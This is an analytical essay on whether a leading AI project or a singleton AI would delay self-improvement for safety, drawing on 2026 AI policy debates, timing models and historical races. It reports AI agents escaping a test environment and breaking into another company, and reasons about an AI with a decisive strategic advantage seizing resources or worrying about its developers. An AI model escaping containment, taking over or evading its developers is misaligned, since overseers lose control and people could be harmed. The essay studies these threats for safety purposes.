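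Their estimates of the danger had also just gone up. A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, Amodei writes that this incident and AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI convinced him to call for a slowdown. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, mainly so that others could verify its commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed him.

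David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, replied that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes his post, which told them to agree not to build superintelligence but to stop asking for exemptions from antitrust law to "form a cartel". He is right that the numbers are favorable, since two companies with a growing lead are about as easy a coalition to form as one could hope for. But it is hard to see how they could safely agree on a pace without the exemption he rejects. AI Impacts similarly asks whether Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei really couldn't work out the verification and policing if they decided on a mutual pause.

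Not every company wanted a coalition. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the heads of Nvidia and Meta played down the danger of runaway AI. On September 29, company leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House that provides for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) points out that nobody can enforce it in court. Audits may help reveal cheating on an agreed pace of development, but the accord did not set one.

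Amodei's next proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. It calls for a law with risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, limits tied to capability and a "speed limit" on self-improvement. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the speed limit would bar a company from using a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

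Anthropic adopted its own wait of only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Amodei said the company might lengthen it. One would expect a wait of 14 days rather than 60 from a company that wants restraint but fears being the only one to practise it, though the shorter wait could also reflect caution about an untried rule. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues.

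Such a rule may delay superintelligence only modestly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, whereas Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. The delays were short because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. However, the wait comes just after a stronger model is finished, when Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest, so even 60 days of testing might remove much of the risk.

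Other companies supported limits, though not necessarily this one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was no way forward without regulation. Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because only large companies can afford its fixed costs. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, which weakens that objection. By contrast, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes safety experts who think the plan is too weak, and a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence.

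By early December, Congress had passed no new laws on the matter. Ways to detect cheating were also limited. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that companies could game their risk reports, and that they have given embedded evaluators less access than promised in order to protect their intellectual property. The evaluation nonprofit METR found that AI help had made Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. If secret projects speed up as much, evaluators will have much less time to notice them.

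China remains the most important outsider. Amodei wants to hold it back with export controls on chips, limits on its use of foreign data centres and better protection for model weights, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). If these measures work, the American companies could pace themselves for a while without China's agreement. But *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* asks whether China could be hiding large data centres, and whether the United States could risk slowing down for even a month if a Chinese company might steal its best model. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This could help after an accident, but a government hiding a training run would have no reason to report it.

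## Would a singleton in fact go slowly?

If a coalition deals with its cheats and outsiders, or a single AI wins the contest outright, nobody can overtake the resulting singleton while it tests its next upgrade. But waiting delays the upgrade's benefits, and some of them may no longer be available by the time the singleton upgrades.

### What a year of delay costs

Going slowly seems to sacrifice an enormous amount if a singleton's goal can use unlimited resources. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many people an advanced civilization could simulate using the energy of the stars in our galactic supercluster. The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars, each of which could power about 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain needs about 10¹⁷. That is enough to simulate 10³⁸ people at a time, so each second of delay loses the potential for about 10²⁹ lives. Even if only biological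 humans count, with ten billion around each star, the loss is over ten trillion potential lives per second.

Bostrom concludes that this is a reason for caution rather than haste. A year's delay loses a tiny part of a future that could last billions of years, while a catastrophe could lose all of it. He calculates that cutting existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of potential) by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. The same arithmetic applies to an AI whose goal is to fill the galaxies with paper clips.

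*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) gives a more exact figure for the loss. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, nothing that leaves Earth today can reach a galaxy more than about 16.5 billion light-years away. This radius shrinks by about one light-year every year, so the volume inside it shrinks each year by 3/16.5 billion, or roughly one part in 5 billion, which is about three galaxies. A delay of a million years loses 0.02 percent of the reachable galaxies, and a billion years loses 20 percent.

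At this rate, one percentage point of risk is worth about 50 million years. Ord's figure depends on the standard cosmological model, and these limits may not apply if the expansion of space doesn't keep accelerating.

### Decades or millennia?

An agent willing to wait 50 million years may still have no reason to wait that long. The yearly loss of galaxies can replace the overtaking rate in the timing formula. If the upgrade risk starts at 50 percent and T is one year, so that testing cuts the risk by a factor of 2.7 every year, the singleton should upgrade after about 22 years. By then the risk is about one in 5 billion, and further testing would lose more in galaxies than it gained in safety. If T is ten years, the wait is about 190 years. A yearly loss five times larger would shorten the 22-year wait by less than two years.

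These waits are short because the risk falls at a constant rate and soon almost disappears. Testing alone may not achieve that, since halving the bound on a failure rate requires twice as much testing. If the risk after t years were instead 50/(1 + t) percent, which is 25 percent after one year and 5 percent after nine, the singleton should wait 50,000 years.

The table compares the two cases for several costs of waiting, which could come from lost galaxies, disasters, impatience or rivals.

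| Yearly cost of waiting | Wait if the risk falls at a constant rate | Risk accepted | Wait if the risk falls ever more slowly | Risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 billion | 22 years | 1 in 5 billion | 50,000 years | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 13 years | 1 in a million | 700 years | 1 in 1,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.5 years | 1 in 10,000 | 70 years | 1 in 140 |
| 3% | 2.8 years | 3% | 3.3 years | 12% |
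| 50% | 5 months | 33% | 3 months | 39% |

The wait could be even longer if testing can't remove all the risk. Suppose testing has reduced the risk to 4 percent and can't reduce it further. The singleton could upgrade now or look for a new kind of verification that would remove the remaining risk. Another year of looking loses one part in 5 billion, so it is worthwhile if the chance of success that year exceeds about one in 200 million. A patient singleton should therefore keep looking until it is almost certain that no better method exists.

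### Goals that are short of time

An agent that discounts the future values a benefit less the later it comes. In the formula, a discount rate has the same effect as an overtaking rate, provided the agent has little to enjoy while it waits. A singleton that discounts at 3 percent a year should upgrade after 2.8 years in the constant-rate case. One that discounts at 50 percent should hurry as much as an agent with a rival close behind.

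A singleton also has reason to hurry if its goal has a deadline. Suppose it cares only about the next ten years and can achieve very little until it upgrades. With a T of one year, it should wait about 19 months and accept an 11 percent risk. If it cares only about the next year, it should upgrade immediately and accept a 50 percent risk.

A goal that the agent has largely achieved has the opposite effect. If a singleton already gets 90 percent of what a successful upgrade would give it, 0.9 replaces r, the value of a rival's success. At a discount rate of 3 percent, it should wait about five years, until the risk is 0.3 percent, and it should never accept a risk above 10 percent. A singleton that already gets 99 percent should never accept a risk above 1 percent, so if the risk can't fall below 4 percent, it should never upgrade itself.

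An AI with an easily achieved goal may still keep acquiring resources. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paper clips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that it counted correctly and that every clip meets the specifications. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the AI has no other use for the resources. If it is already 99.9999 percent sure that it has succeeded, upgrading itself can raise that probability by at most one in a million. It would therefore be extremely careful about modifying its own mind, yet it might still take over the solar system to build better measuring equipment.

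A singleton can also delay longer than its own goals justify. In the 2026 working paper on timing, Bostrom describes people who weigh immediate downsides far more heavily than distant ones, like a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the edge of the cold water. Someone who feels this way about launching superintelligence may postpone it every time the date arrives. Competition would probably end such procrastination, so Bostrom worries about it more when a single actor is in charge. A coalition run by people might have this weakness, though an AI need not.

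### How much risk is the prize worth?

Once further verification would no longer reduce the risk, the singleton must decide whether to accept what remains. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) studies this choice for a planner who has no rivals and wants people to be as well off as possible.

In the simplest version, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of ending humanity. The planner should keep using it until

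v(c) = g/δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. An American consumes about $40,000 a year, and a year of life is worth about $250,000, so v is about 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because extra consumption comes to matter less to them relative to staying alive. Since g/δ is 10, the planner should stop when v reaches 10.

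How quickly v rises depends on the utility function. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of happiness, and v rises very slowly. The planner uses AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. Economists also use functions in which the benefits of consumption fall off faster, as measured by a parameter γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If γ is 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, when people are 57 percent richer and the total risk is 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the planner never starts with either function.

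Jones then asks how much risk the planner would accept in a single gamble for infinite consumption. The most is 93 percent when utility is almost logarithmic, 7 percent when γ is 2, and 2.6 percent when γ is 3. These limits differ because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. When γ is 2, people today already have six-sevenths of the maximum utility, so even infinite consumption could justify a risk of only one in seven. Ordinary growth would give them part of the remainder anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7 percent.

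An AI whose utility rises in proportion to the number of paper clips has no upper limit on its utility, so even a very high risk would not make it refuse an upgrade forever. A singleton with bounded goals is therefore much more likely than one with unbounded goals to stop upgrading when it faces a risk it cannot reduce, though both should test first if testing helps.

The prospect of longer lives can lead even a cautious planner to accept much more risk. If AI brings 10 percent growth and also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk for a γ of 2 rises from 5 to 29 percent. Extra wealth adds less and less utility as utility nears its ceiling, but extra years of life can be compared directly with the years that people might lose.

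Longer lives are central to Bostrom's working paper. If the choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would increase life expectancy at any risk below 97 percent. When people can wait for safety to improve, the best delay is usually less than ten years. With an initial risk of 50 percent and a T of one year, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of about three years, compared with 22 for an agent whose only loss from waiting is galaxies. A planner acting for people now alive would therefore have to hurry even if it ruled the world.

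Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. But the paper deliberately leaves out future generations, and Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that the right pace depends on whether they count. Safety should come first for somebody who wants as many good lives as possible, but somebody who cares only about existing people must balance it against the risk that those people die of old age. A singleton that served both aims would have to decide how much weight to give each.

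### Does a singleton need the upgrade at all?

A singleton may be able to achieve most of its goals without becoming any smarter. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* introduces a "wise-singleton sustainability threshold" for the capabilities it would need. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, a set of capabilities exceeds the threshold if a wise singleton (one that is patient and alert to existential risks) could use them to take over much of the accessible universe. The threshold appears to be low, and human intelligence is already enough. A united and careful humanity with no opponents could develop space travel by ordinary research, even if it took thousands of years.

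An AI with a decisive strategic advantage is almost certainly above this threshold. If it can settle the galaxies at its present level of intelligence, it no longer loses them by postponing an upgrade. The upgrade might still help it use them better. But if its present abilities would eventually give it 95 percent of what it could ever get, it should refuse any upgrade with a risk above 5 percent. If the risk can never be brought below that limit, the AI could be justified in never upgrading.

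The threshold is low only for a singleton that stays wise and united for as long as its slow progress takes. An AI that can't keep its copies in agreement for a thousand years might need better ways to coordinate them before it can safely go slowly, and it might have to upgrade itself to develop them.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom lists reasons why a singleton might choose not to develop a technology. It may have no use for the technology, find it too expensive to develop, have values that rule it out, or have promised not to develop it. Most important here, it may doubt its own stability. For example, a world government might avoid a useful technology because rebels could use it too, or avoid anything that made weapons of mass destruction easy to build in case the government later fell apart.

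A singleton has no rivals, but it could create one by upgrading itself. A more capable successor running on a test computer would be the most dangerous rival it could have. If the singleton consists of many copies, a group of them could steal the upgrade and use it against the rest. If the singleton broke up, each faction would know how to build a successor, and the race it had escaped would start again with better technology.

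Doubt about its own stability can also give a singleton reason to hurry. If it has a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year and the upgrade would end that danger, it should wait no longer than an agent with an overtaking rate of 0.01, whose limit in the earlier example was 3.9 years. But if the upgrade is as likely to cause a revolt as to prevent one, the risk of collapse is a reason to leave the technology alone.

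### Dangers that remain without rivals

**Natural disasters** threaten a singleton as long as it lives on one planet. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) treats such background dangers as a drawback of waiting and finds that deployment risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Risks that high would not be rational for a singleton that faced only a one-in-a-million chance of disaster each year. In the table, it accepts a risk of at most one in 1,400.

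A singleton could reduce this danger by spreading out, since, as Ord points out, a civilization with independent settlements on many planets and around many stars is much harder to destroy. But distant settlements may drift away from the original goals, and for a long time they could still interfere with each other. Preventing this is difficult when a message to a neighbouring group of galaxies takes millions of years. After about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will cut each group of galaxies off from the others, so a revolt in one will no longer spread.

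A singleton that settles space before upgrading itself trades natural dangers for political ones. It could send out simple machines that only gather resources and wait for instructions, but the more limited they are, the less they can do about unexpected problems. It might do better to settle a few nearby stars first, where it can still supervise the settlements, and test its upgrades there.

**Alien civilizations** could claim distant galaxies before the singleton arrives. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, models where the domains of two civilizations would meet if both expanded as quickly as possible. Almost any expanding civilization that one could plausibly observe would limit the observer's own future expansion to some extent.

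Competition with a distant alien civilization gives a singleton little reason to hurry. If both civilizations expand at nearly the speed of light, a year's delay by the singleton moves the border between them by roughly half a light-year. Over distances of billions of light-years, that loss is about as small as the loss from cosmic expansion. Aliens would change the timing much more if they could soon reach the singleton's home or might already be present undetected.

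### How could it know that its lead is secure?

The most immediate worry is a hidden project on Earth. A leader can count its rivals' known data centres, but it needs to know whether anybody could catch up during the years it plans to spend on testing.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, studies when an early lead in AI lasts. It models two competing economies and tracks the gaps between them in technology, use of AI and hardware. Better technology leads to wider use, wider use produces experience that improves the technology, and the profits pay for more hardware. Imitation narrows the gaps. In thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions, the lead either fades or, once the feedback is strong enough, grows until the follower can no longer compete, and a modest lead can do either.

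The size of a lead is therefore poor evidence that it is secure. Suppose two leaders are each two years ahead. If one lead grows by 20 percent a year and the other shrinks by 20 percent a year, after five years the first will be about five years long and the second about eight months. Sytsma recommends watching how quickly the use of AI spreads, how much each side invests in hardware, and how much AI systems improve through use.

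A leader that wants to pause also needs to know what makes its lead grow. Sytsma finds that a lead can become permanent without any recursive self-improvement, through wider use and reinvested profits alone. Such a leader could stop upgrading its AI and still pull further ahead. But if a lead grows because AI speeds up AI research, a pause would remove the cause of that growth. Sytsma assumes that AI systems reliably do what their owners want, so the model can't show how a failed upgrade would affect the lead.

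Even a short lead might be decisive if progress is fast. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, considered a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. In the faster future, a lead of four months to three years would be equivalent to those 30 years. A project could gain such a lead by using everyone's published discoveries while keeping its own secret. Kokotajlo thought leaks would not become 10 to 100 times more common, because people would still be doing the leaking. He gave at least a 30 percent chance that one project would become able to take over the world.

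Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. One difficulty with it is that faster progress also helps followers. If a project is a year ahead and AI then makes everybody's research ten times faster, the second project needs only about five weeks to repeat what the leader did in that year. The leader is still ahead by as many discoveries as before, but has much less time. Whether it can still be careful depends on whether verification also becomes ten times faster, but flaws that appear only after months of operation would take just as long to find.

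Even small doubts about its lead can lead a singleton to upgrade much sooner. Suppose it thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a hidden rival exists, and that such a rival would overtake it at a rate of 0.5 a year. With a starting risk of 50 percent and a T of one year, it should upgrade after about nine years instead of 22. If the chance of a rival is 10 percent, it should upgrade after 4.4 years, when the risk has fallen to 0.6 percent.

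This kind of doubt fades with time, because a hidden rival would probably have acted within ten or twenty years, but a new rival could still appear in any year. If the chance of that is one in 1,000 every year, and the upgrade risk falls ever more slowly as in the table, the singleton should wait about 22 years and accept an upgrade risk of 2.2 percent, instead of waiting 50,000 years for a risk of one in 100,000. It would still be far more careful than an agent in a close race, but nearly all of the extra time its lead seemed to offer would be useless.

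A singleton can regain some of that time by watching for rivals. If better monitoring lowers the yearly risk from rivals from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the singleton should wait about 70 years and can reduce the upgrade risk to 0.7 percent. But monitoring cannot rule out every rival. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence might think it lives in a simulation run by another superintelligence. An AI that suddenly finds itself in charge of the world, with nobody able to stop it, has some reason to wonder whether it is being tested.

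## Do leaders in real contests slow down?

No AI has held a secure lead, so the nearest evidence comes from firms, athletes, states and AI companies. They are an imperfect guide to a self-improving AI because they seldom risk changing what they want by advancing. But their behavior shows whether leaders use the time a lead gives them.

### Firms

The disk drive industry is a good place to study a technology race because the maker of the drive with the highest storage density could take customers from all its rivals. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that firms behind the leader innovated more than the leader did. The pattern held after he allowed for differences in technological opportunity and access to money. It was weaker when firms made drives for their own computers or when many new firms were entering, since firms then have less reason to respond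 to any particular rival.

A firm's distance from the leaders also mattered. *Knowledge Diffusion through Employee Mobility* (Franco and Filson, 2000) summarizes Lerner's work as showing that, in the 1970s and 1980s, firms close behind the leaders tended to catch up, while those further back were more likely to leave the industry. This resembles the patent-race models, in which a follower gives up once the gap is large enough.

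The usual explanation is that a leader's new product competes with its old one. Suppose the best drive on the market earns its maker 60 a year and a better one would earn 100. The leader would gain 40 by inventing it, but a follower that now earns 10 would gain 90. The forum post *Is AI like disk drives?* asks whether AI companies face similar payoffs. The companies may not if a better model mostly brings in new customers instead of replacing sales of the old one.

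Other industries also suggest that leaders slow down when they face little competition. In a survey of research on competition and innovation, Gilbert gives the example of American dishwashers, which changed little between 1960 and the mid-1980s. Three firms dominated the market for built-in machines during the later part of that period, and inventors received about 80 dishwasher patents a year. By 2004, after European firms had entered, the figure was about 300. Gilbert warns that the technology also changed in those years, so competition may not explain the whole increase. He also describes a study of 94 industries, which found that growing imports raised labour productivity most clearly where a few firms had dominated.

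However, Blundell, Griffith and Van Reenen, whose work Gilbert also describes, found that the larger firms within an industry introduced more innovations, perhaps to keep rivals out. Gilbert thinks most tests don't support this kind of pre-emption. He also points out that a leader that invests twice as much as each of eight equally capable competitors has only a 2 in 10 chance of making the next discovery.

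Some firms may not be racing at all. In *Racing To Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson (1994) studied ten large drug companies using more than 17 years of internal data. In a winner-take-all race, a firm would be expected to respond when a rival spent more on a line of research. But spending was only very weakly correlated between firms, and the correlation disappeared once Cockburn and Henderson accounted for scientific opportunities that everybody could see. Changes in spending weren't correlated either. The best predictor of a company's investment in a research programme was how much it had invested in that programme before.

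Rivals' discoveries were also correlated with a company's own success, which suggests that the companies learned from each other. Cockburn and Henderson caution that some models of strategic behavior could also explain these figures, and they studied only the search for promising drugs, not the later trials. Still, if companies in an industry famous for racing mostly carried on as before, losing a rival might not have changed much.

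None of these studies shows a leader being careful. A disk-drive maker that holds back a new product is protecting its revenue, and it doesn't necessarily spend the time on testing.

### Weightlifters

In sport, researchers can sometimes observe directly how much risk a leader takes. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympics and at World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Each lifter gets six attempts and announces the weight before each one. A heavier weight scores more, but the lifter is more likely to fail and score nothing for that attempt.

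The researchers compared the same athlete's choices at different ranks within one competition. Lifters attempted at least 1.8 kilograms more when in sixth place than when in first, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Further down the ranking the extra risk shrank, and below 17th place lifters were about as cautious as leaders. Among neighbouring ranks, risk-taking differed most between first and second and between third, the last medal position, and fourth. The athletes seem to have taken more risk when it could win them something, as the models of leaders and followers predict.

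The gaps between athletes also mattered. Compared with lifters who had close rivals on both sides, those with a rival just ahead and a comfortable gap behind attempted 1.2 kilograms more, while those with a rival just behind and a large gap ahead attempted 1.2 kilograms less. So a safe margin made lifters bolder if they had somebody to overtake. An AI that leads its rivals but is still seeking a decisive strategic advantage may be more like the lifter in second place than the one in first, who has nobody left to pass.

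Leaders also performed worse. At a given weight, a lifter was at least 10 percent more likely to succeed when ranked sixth than when ranked first. Genakos and Pagliero think the most likely reason is psychological pressure, since lifters also did worse at the more prestigious competitions and tiredness explained little.

Not every contest follows this pattern. *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking, and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* reports on professional teams. In theory, the leading teams should have tried harder or sabotaged their opponents, and the trailing teams should have taken more risks. The data supported none of these predictions. Failure is also much less serious in weightlifting than in self-improvement, because an athlete who drops the bar can usually try again.

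### The Manhattan Project loses its rival

The American atomic bomb project began largely because scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In late November 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. If the danger of being overtaken had been the only reason for haste, the project could have slowed down then.

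The Manhattan Project sped up after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, testified in 1954 that his staff had never worked harder to save time than after the surrender. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left at the end of 1944 because the German threat had gone, and he seems to have been the only scientist to leave for that reason. He later wrote that the colleagues who stayed most often said they were curious whether the bomb would work. Others hoped that it would shorten the war with Japan, or worried about their careers.

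The great majority of the project's more than 100,000 workers could not have reacted to the news from Strasbourg, because secrecy kept them from knowing what they were building or how far the Germans had got.

The people in charge had other reasons to hurry. Soldiers and civilians were dying in the Pacific every day. The Manhattan Project had cost nearly two billion dollars, and James Byrnes, then head of war mobilisation, warned President Roosevelt in March 1945 that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project failed. President Truman was due to meet Stalin at Potsdam in July and wanted to know by then whether he had a bomb.

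This affected how much care the project took. Its leaders scheduled the first test for July 16, the day before the conference opened. Thunderstorms crossed the site that night, and rain could have concentrated the radioactive fallout on people nearby, but the leaders delayed the test by only an hour and a half. The uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima had no full-scale test, partly because its designers trusted the simple mechanism and partly because uranium was scarce.

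The United States was still at war, so this is not a clean test of what a leader does when it loses nothing by delaying. It does show that removing a rival removes only one of the reasons for haste. In the timing model, an agent that fails to adjust to a lower risk of being overtaken has a much lower chance of success than it could have had. For example, an agent that faces an overtaking rate of 0.5 a year plans to upgrade after five months. If the rate drops to 0.01 and the agent keeps to its plan, its chance of success is about 66 percent, compared with 95 percent if it waited longer.

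### Four years of nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. Its stockpile grew slowly at first, according to declassified government figures.

| End of year | American nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

Very little of the early slowness was deliberate restraint, and the government did not fully notice that its most important advantage was decaying. Many scientists went back to their universities, and Congress took until August 1946 to settle who would control atomic energy. Swelling graphite in the plutonium reactors forced their operators to shut one down and run the others at reduced power. In April 1947 David Lilienthal, who chaired the new Atomic Energy Commission, told Truman that the country had no assembled bombs ready for use.

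The United States did try once to use its lead for safety. Under the Baruch Plan, which it proposed in June 1946, an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear work everywhere, and the United States would eventually have given up its bombs. With a monopoly, the Americans risked fairly little by offering this, since they would keep their weapons until the controls were in place. That same monopoly made the Soviet Union suspicious of the plan, because it would have had to stop its own project while it was still behind. The Soviets wanted the Americans to disarm first, and the plan failed.

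Production then accelerated, and the stockpile nearly quadrupled in 1948, before any rival had a bomb. American planners wanted nuclear weapons to offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe, and the blockade of Berlin that summer made a war seem possible. So despite their large lead in nuclear weapons, the Americans still felt behind in the wider contest.

The hydrogen bomb fits the case for restraint better. The United States put only a small effort into it during its atomic monopoly, although physicists had discussed it since 1942. Two months after the Soviet test, the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers unanimously opposed a crash programme to build one, but Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950. The first device exploded in November 1952. Losing the lead made caution harder to defend. But nobody had a workable design until 1951, so more effort in the 1940s might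 not have produced the weapon much sooner.

The monopoly also shows how badly a leader can misjudge its lead. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime project, thought it might last 20 years. In 1949 the CIA still considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The monopoly lasted only four years, and the Americans had no plan for using that time that would work if the Soviets refused to cooperate.

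### AI companies with a lead of months

The clearest recent case of a leading AI developer holding back a model is Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic explains in the system card that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Defenders could use this ability to repair software, but attackers could use it too. The restriction was voluntary, since Anthropic's safety policy did not require it.

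Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the organisations that got early access to fix their software, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, along with more than 40 others that maintain critical systems. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Willison quotes the company's plan to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model before a wider release. A careful agent would handle a risky upgrade in much the same way.

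Anthropic had a short lead at the time. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a newsletter article, reports that Mythos Preview broadly outperformed Anthropic's two-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 and includes a table showing it ahead of other companies' systems. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* stated that the company was working as quickly as it could towards general access, and that no developer that it knew of had strong enough safeguards yet. The website mythos.one dates the release of Claude Fable 5, a public model with such safeguards, to June 9, so the public waited about two months.

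Anthropic also gave up fairly little by restricting the model. It could still charge its partners, although it promised up to $100 million in free use, and it could still use the model for its own work. Its staff had been using an early version since February 24. The company was worried enough to review the model's alignment before allowing widespread internal use, the first time it had done such a review, but the review took 24 hours.

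For self-improvement, internal use matters more than public release, because a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for two months, but from most of its own staff for a day. In the model's system card, Anthropic calls it alarming that the world seems on course to develop superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry. A company can hold that view and still not slow down if it thinks rivals would overtake it.

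Anthropic kept releasing new versions. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists three further generations of Mythos by November, all with restricted access. The only long interruption it records occurred when American export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable until the government approved its return to a set of US organisations.

The comparison on the same page shows roughly how far ahead Anthropic was in November. On FrontierCode 2.0, a test of programming ability, its Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42.8 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1. Without Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best score would have been Opus 5.5's 45.5 percent, less than three points above OpenAI's. On the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid freelance work, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra 20.8. But Gemini was ahead on a test of business workflows, by 53.9 to 51.4. Nobody can convert these scores precisely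 into months, but no company with these margins could pause for a year and expect to stay ahead.

Other companies have delayed models without being ahead. In July 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman postponed the company's first open-weight language model in years to run more safety tests, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. The model came out on August 5. Chinese developers were leading in open-weight models at the time, so OpenAI had no lead there to give up. The fact that the release couldn't be undone seems to have mattered more than the company's position.

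Being ahead did not always make developers more careful either. Gemini 2.5 Pro went straight to the top of a popular chatbot ranking when Google released it in March 2025, but Google did not publish the model's safety documentation until about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI revised its safety framework to let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It can do so only under certain conditions, including that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Even so, the policy makes OpenAI's caution depend on how the least careful frontier developer behaves.

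Anthropic did become more cautious about internal use during 2026, going from the one-day review in February to the 14-day wait it adopted in November. Its lead doesn't seem to have grown enough to explain this, but Amodei's estimate of the danger had changed, by his own account.

### What would carry over to an AI agent?

In these cases, having a lead meant there was less to lose by delaying, but whether the leader used it to be cautious depended on other factors. The drug companies mostly kept to their established budgets. Los Alamos had a new war aim and a deadline, and Anthropic acted on a specific danger it had seen in testing. Some of these factors would also influence an AI agent.

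The disk-drive makers' incentives apply to an AI only if it already has much of what it wants. An AI that wants as many paper clips as possible has incentives more like a follower's, however far ahead it is, because nearly everything it values still lies in the future. It may delay an upgrade for safety, but it won't delay one because it is satisfied with what it has.

An AI probably has nothing like the weightlifters' nerves, but it might choose its risks the way they chose their weights. The prizes give even an agent without emotions a reason to gamble when it is just behind and to protect its position when it is in front.

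Curiosity and careers kept people at Los Alamos after their original reason for being there, the race with Germany, no longer applied. An AI has no career, and an agent that reconsidered its whole plan whenever the facts changed would have noticed at once that Germany was out of the race. But an AI trained for years to finish tasks quickly might keep hurrying out of something like habit. Secrecy could also be a problem in a large AI project. If a million copies each work on a small part of an upgrade and only a few track the rivals, the rest will continue at full speed until somebody tells them to stop.

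New goals are less of a danger for an AI whose final goals are fixed, but new deadlines are still as much of a danger. The Americans first feared a German atomic bomb, then wanted to end the Pacific war, then worried about the Soviet army, and speed was useful at each stage. An AI that is ahead of every other AI may still worry about human armies or its own developers. It would slow down only after it had dealt with all the threats that mattered to it.

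Outside institutions would do the least to restrain a singleton. The US government could make Mythos 5 unavailable, and Congress could threaten to investigate the Manhattan Project, because both had power over the people doing the work. Nobody has that power over a singleton. If an earlier upgrade impaired its judgment, the only checks left are those that it or its makers built in before it took the lead.
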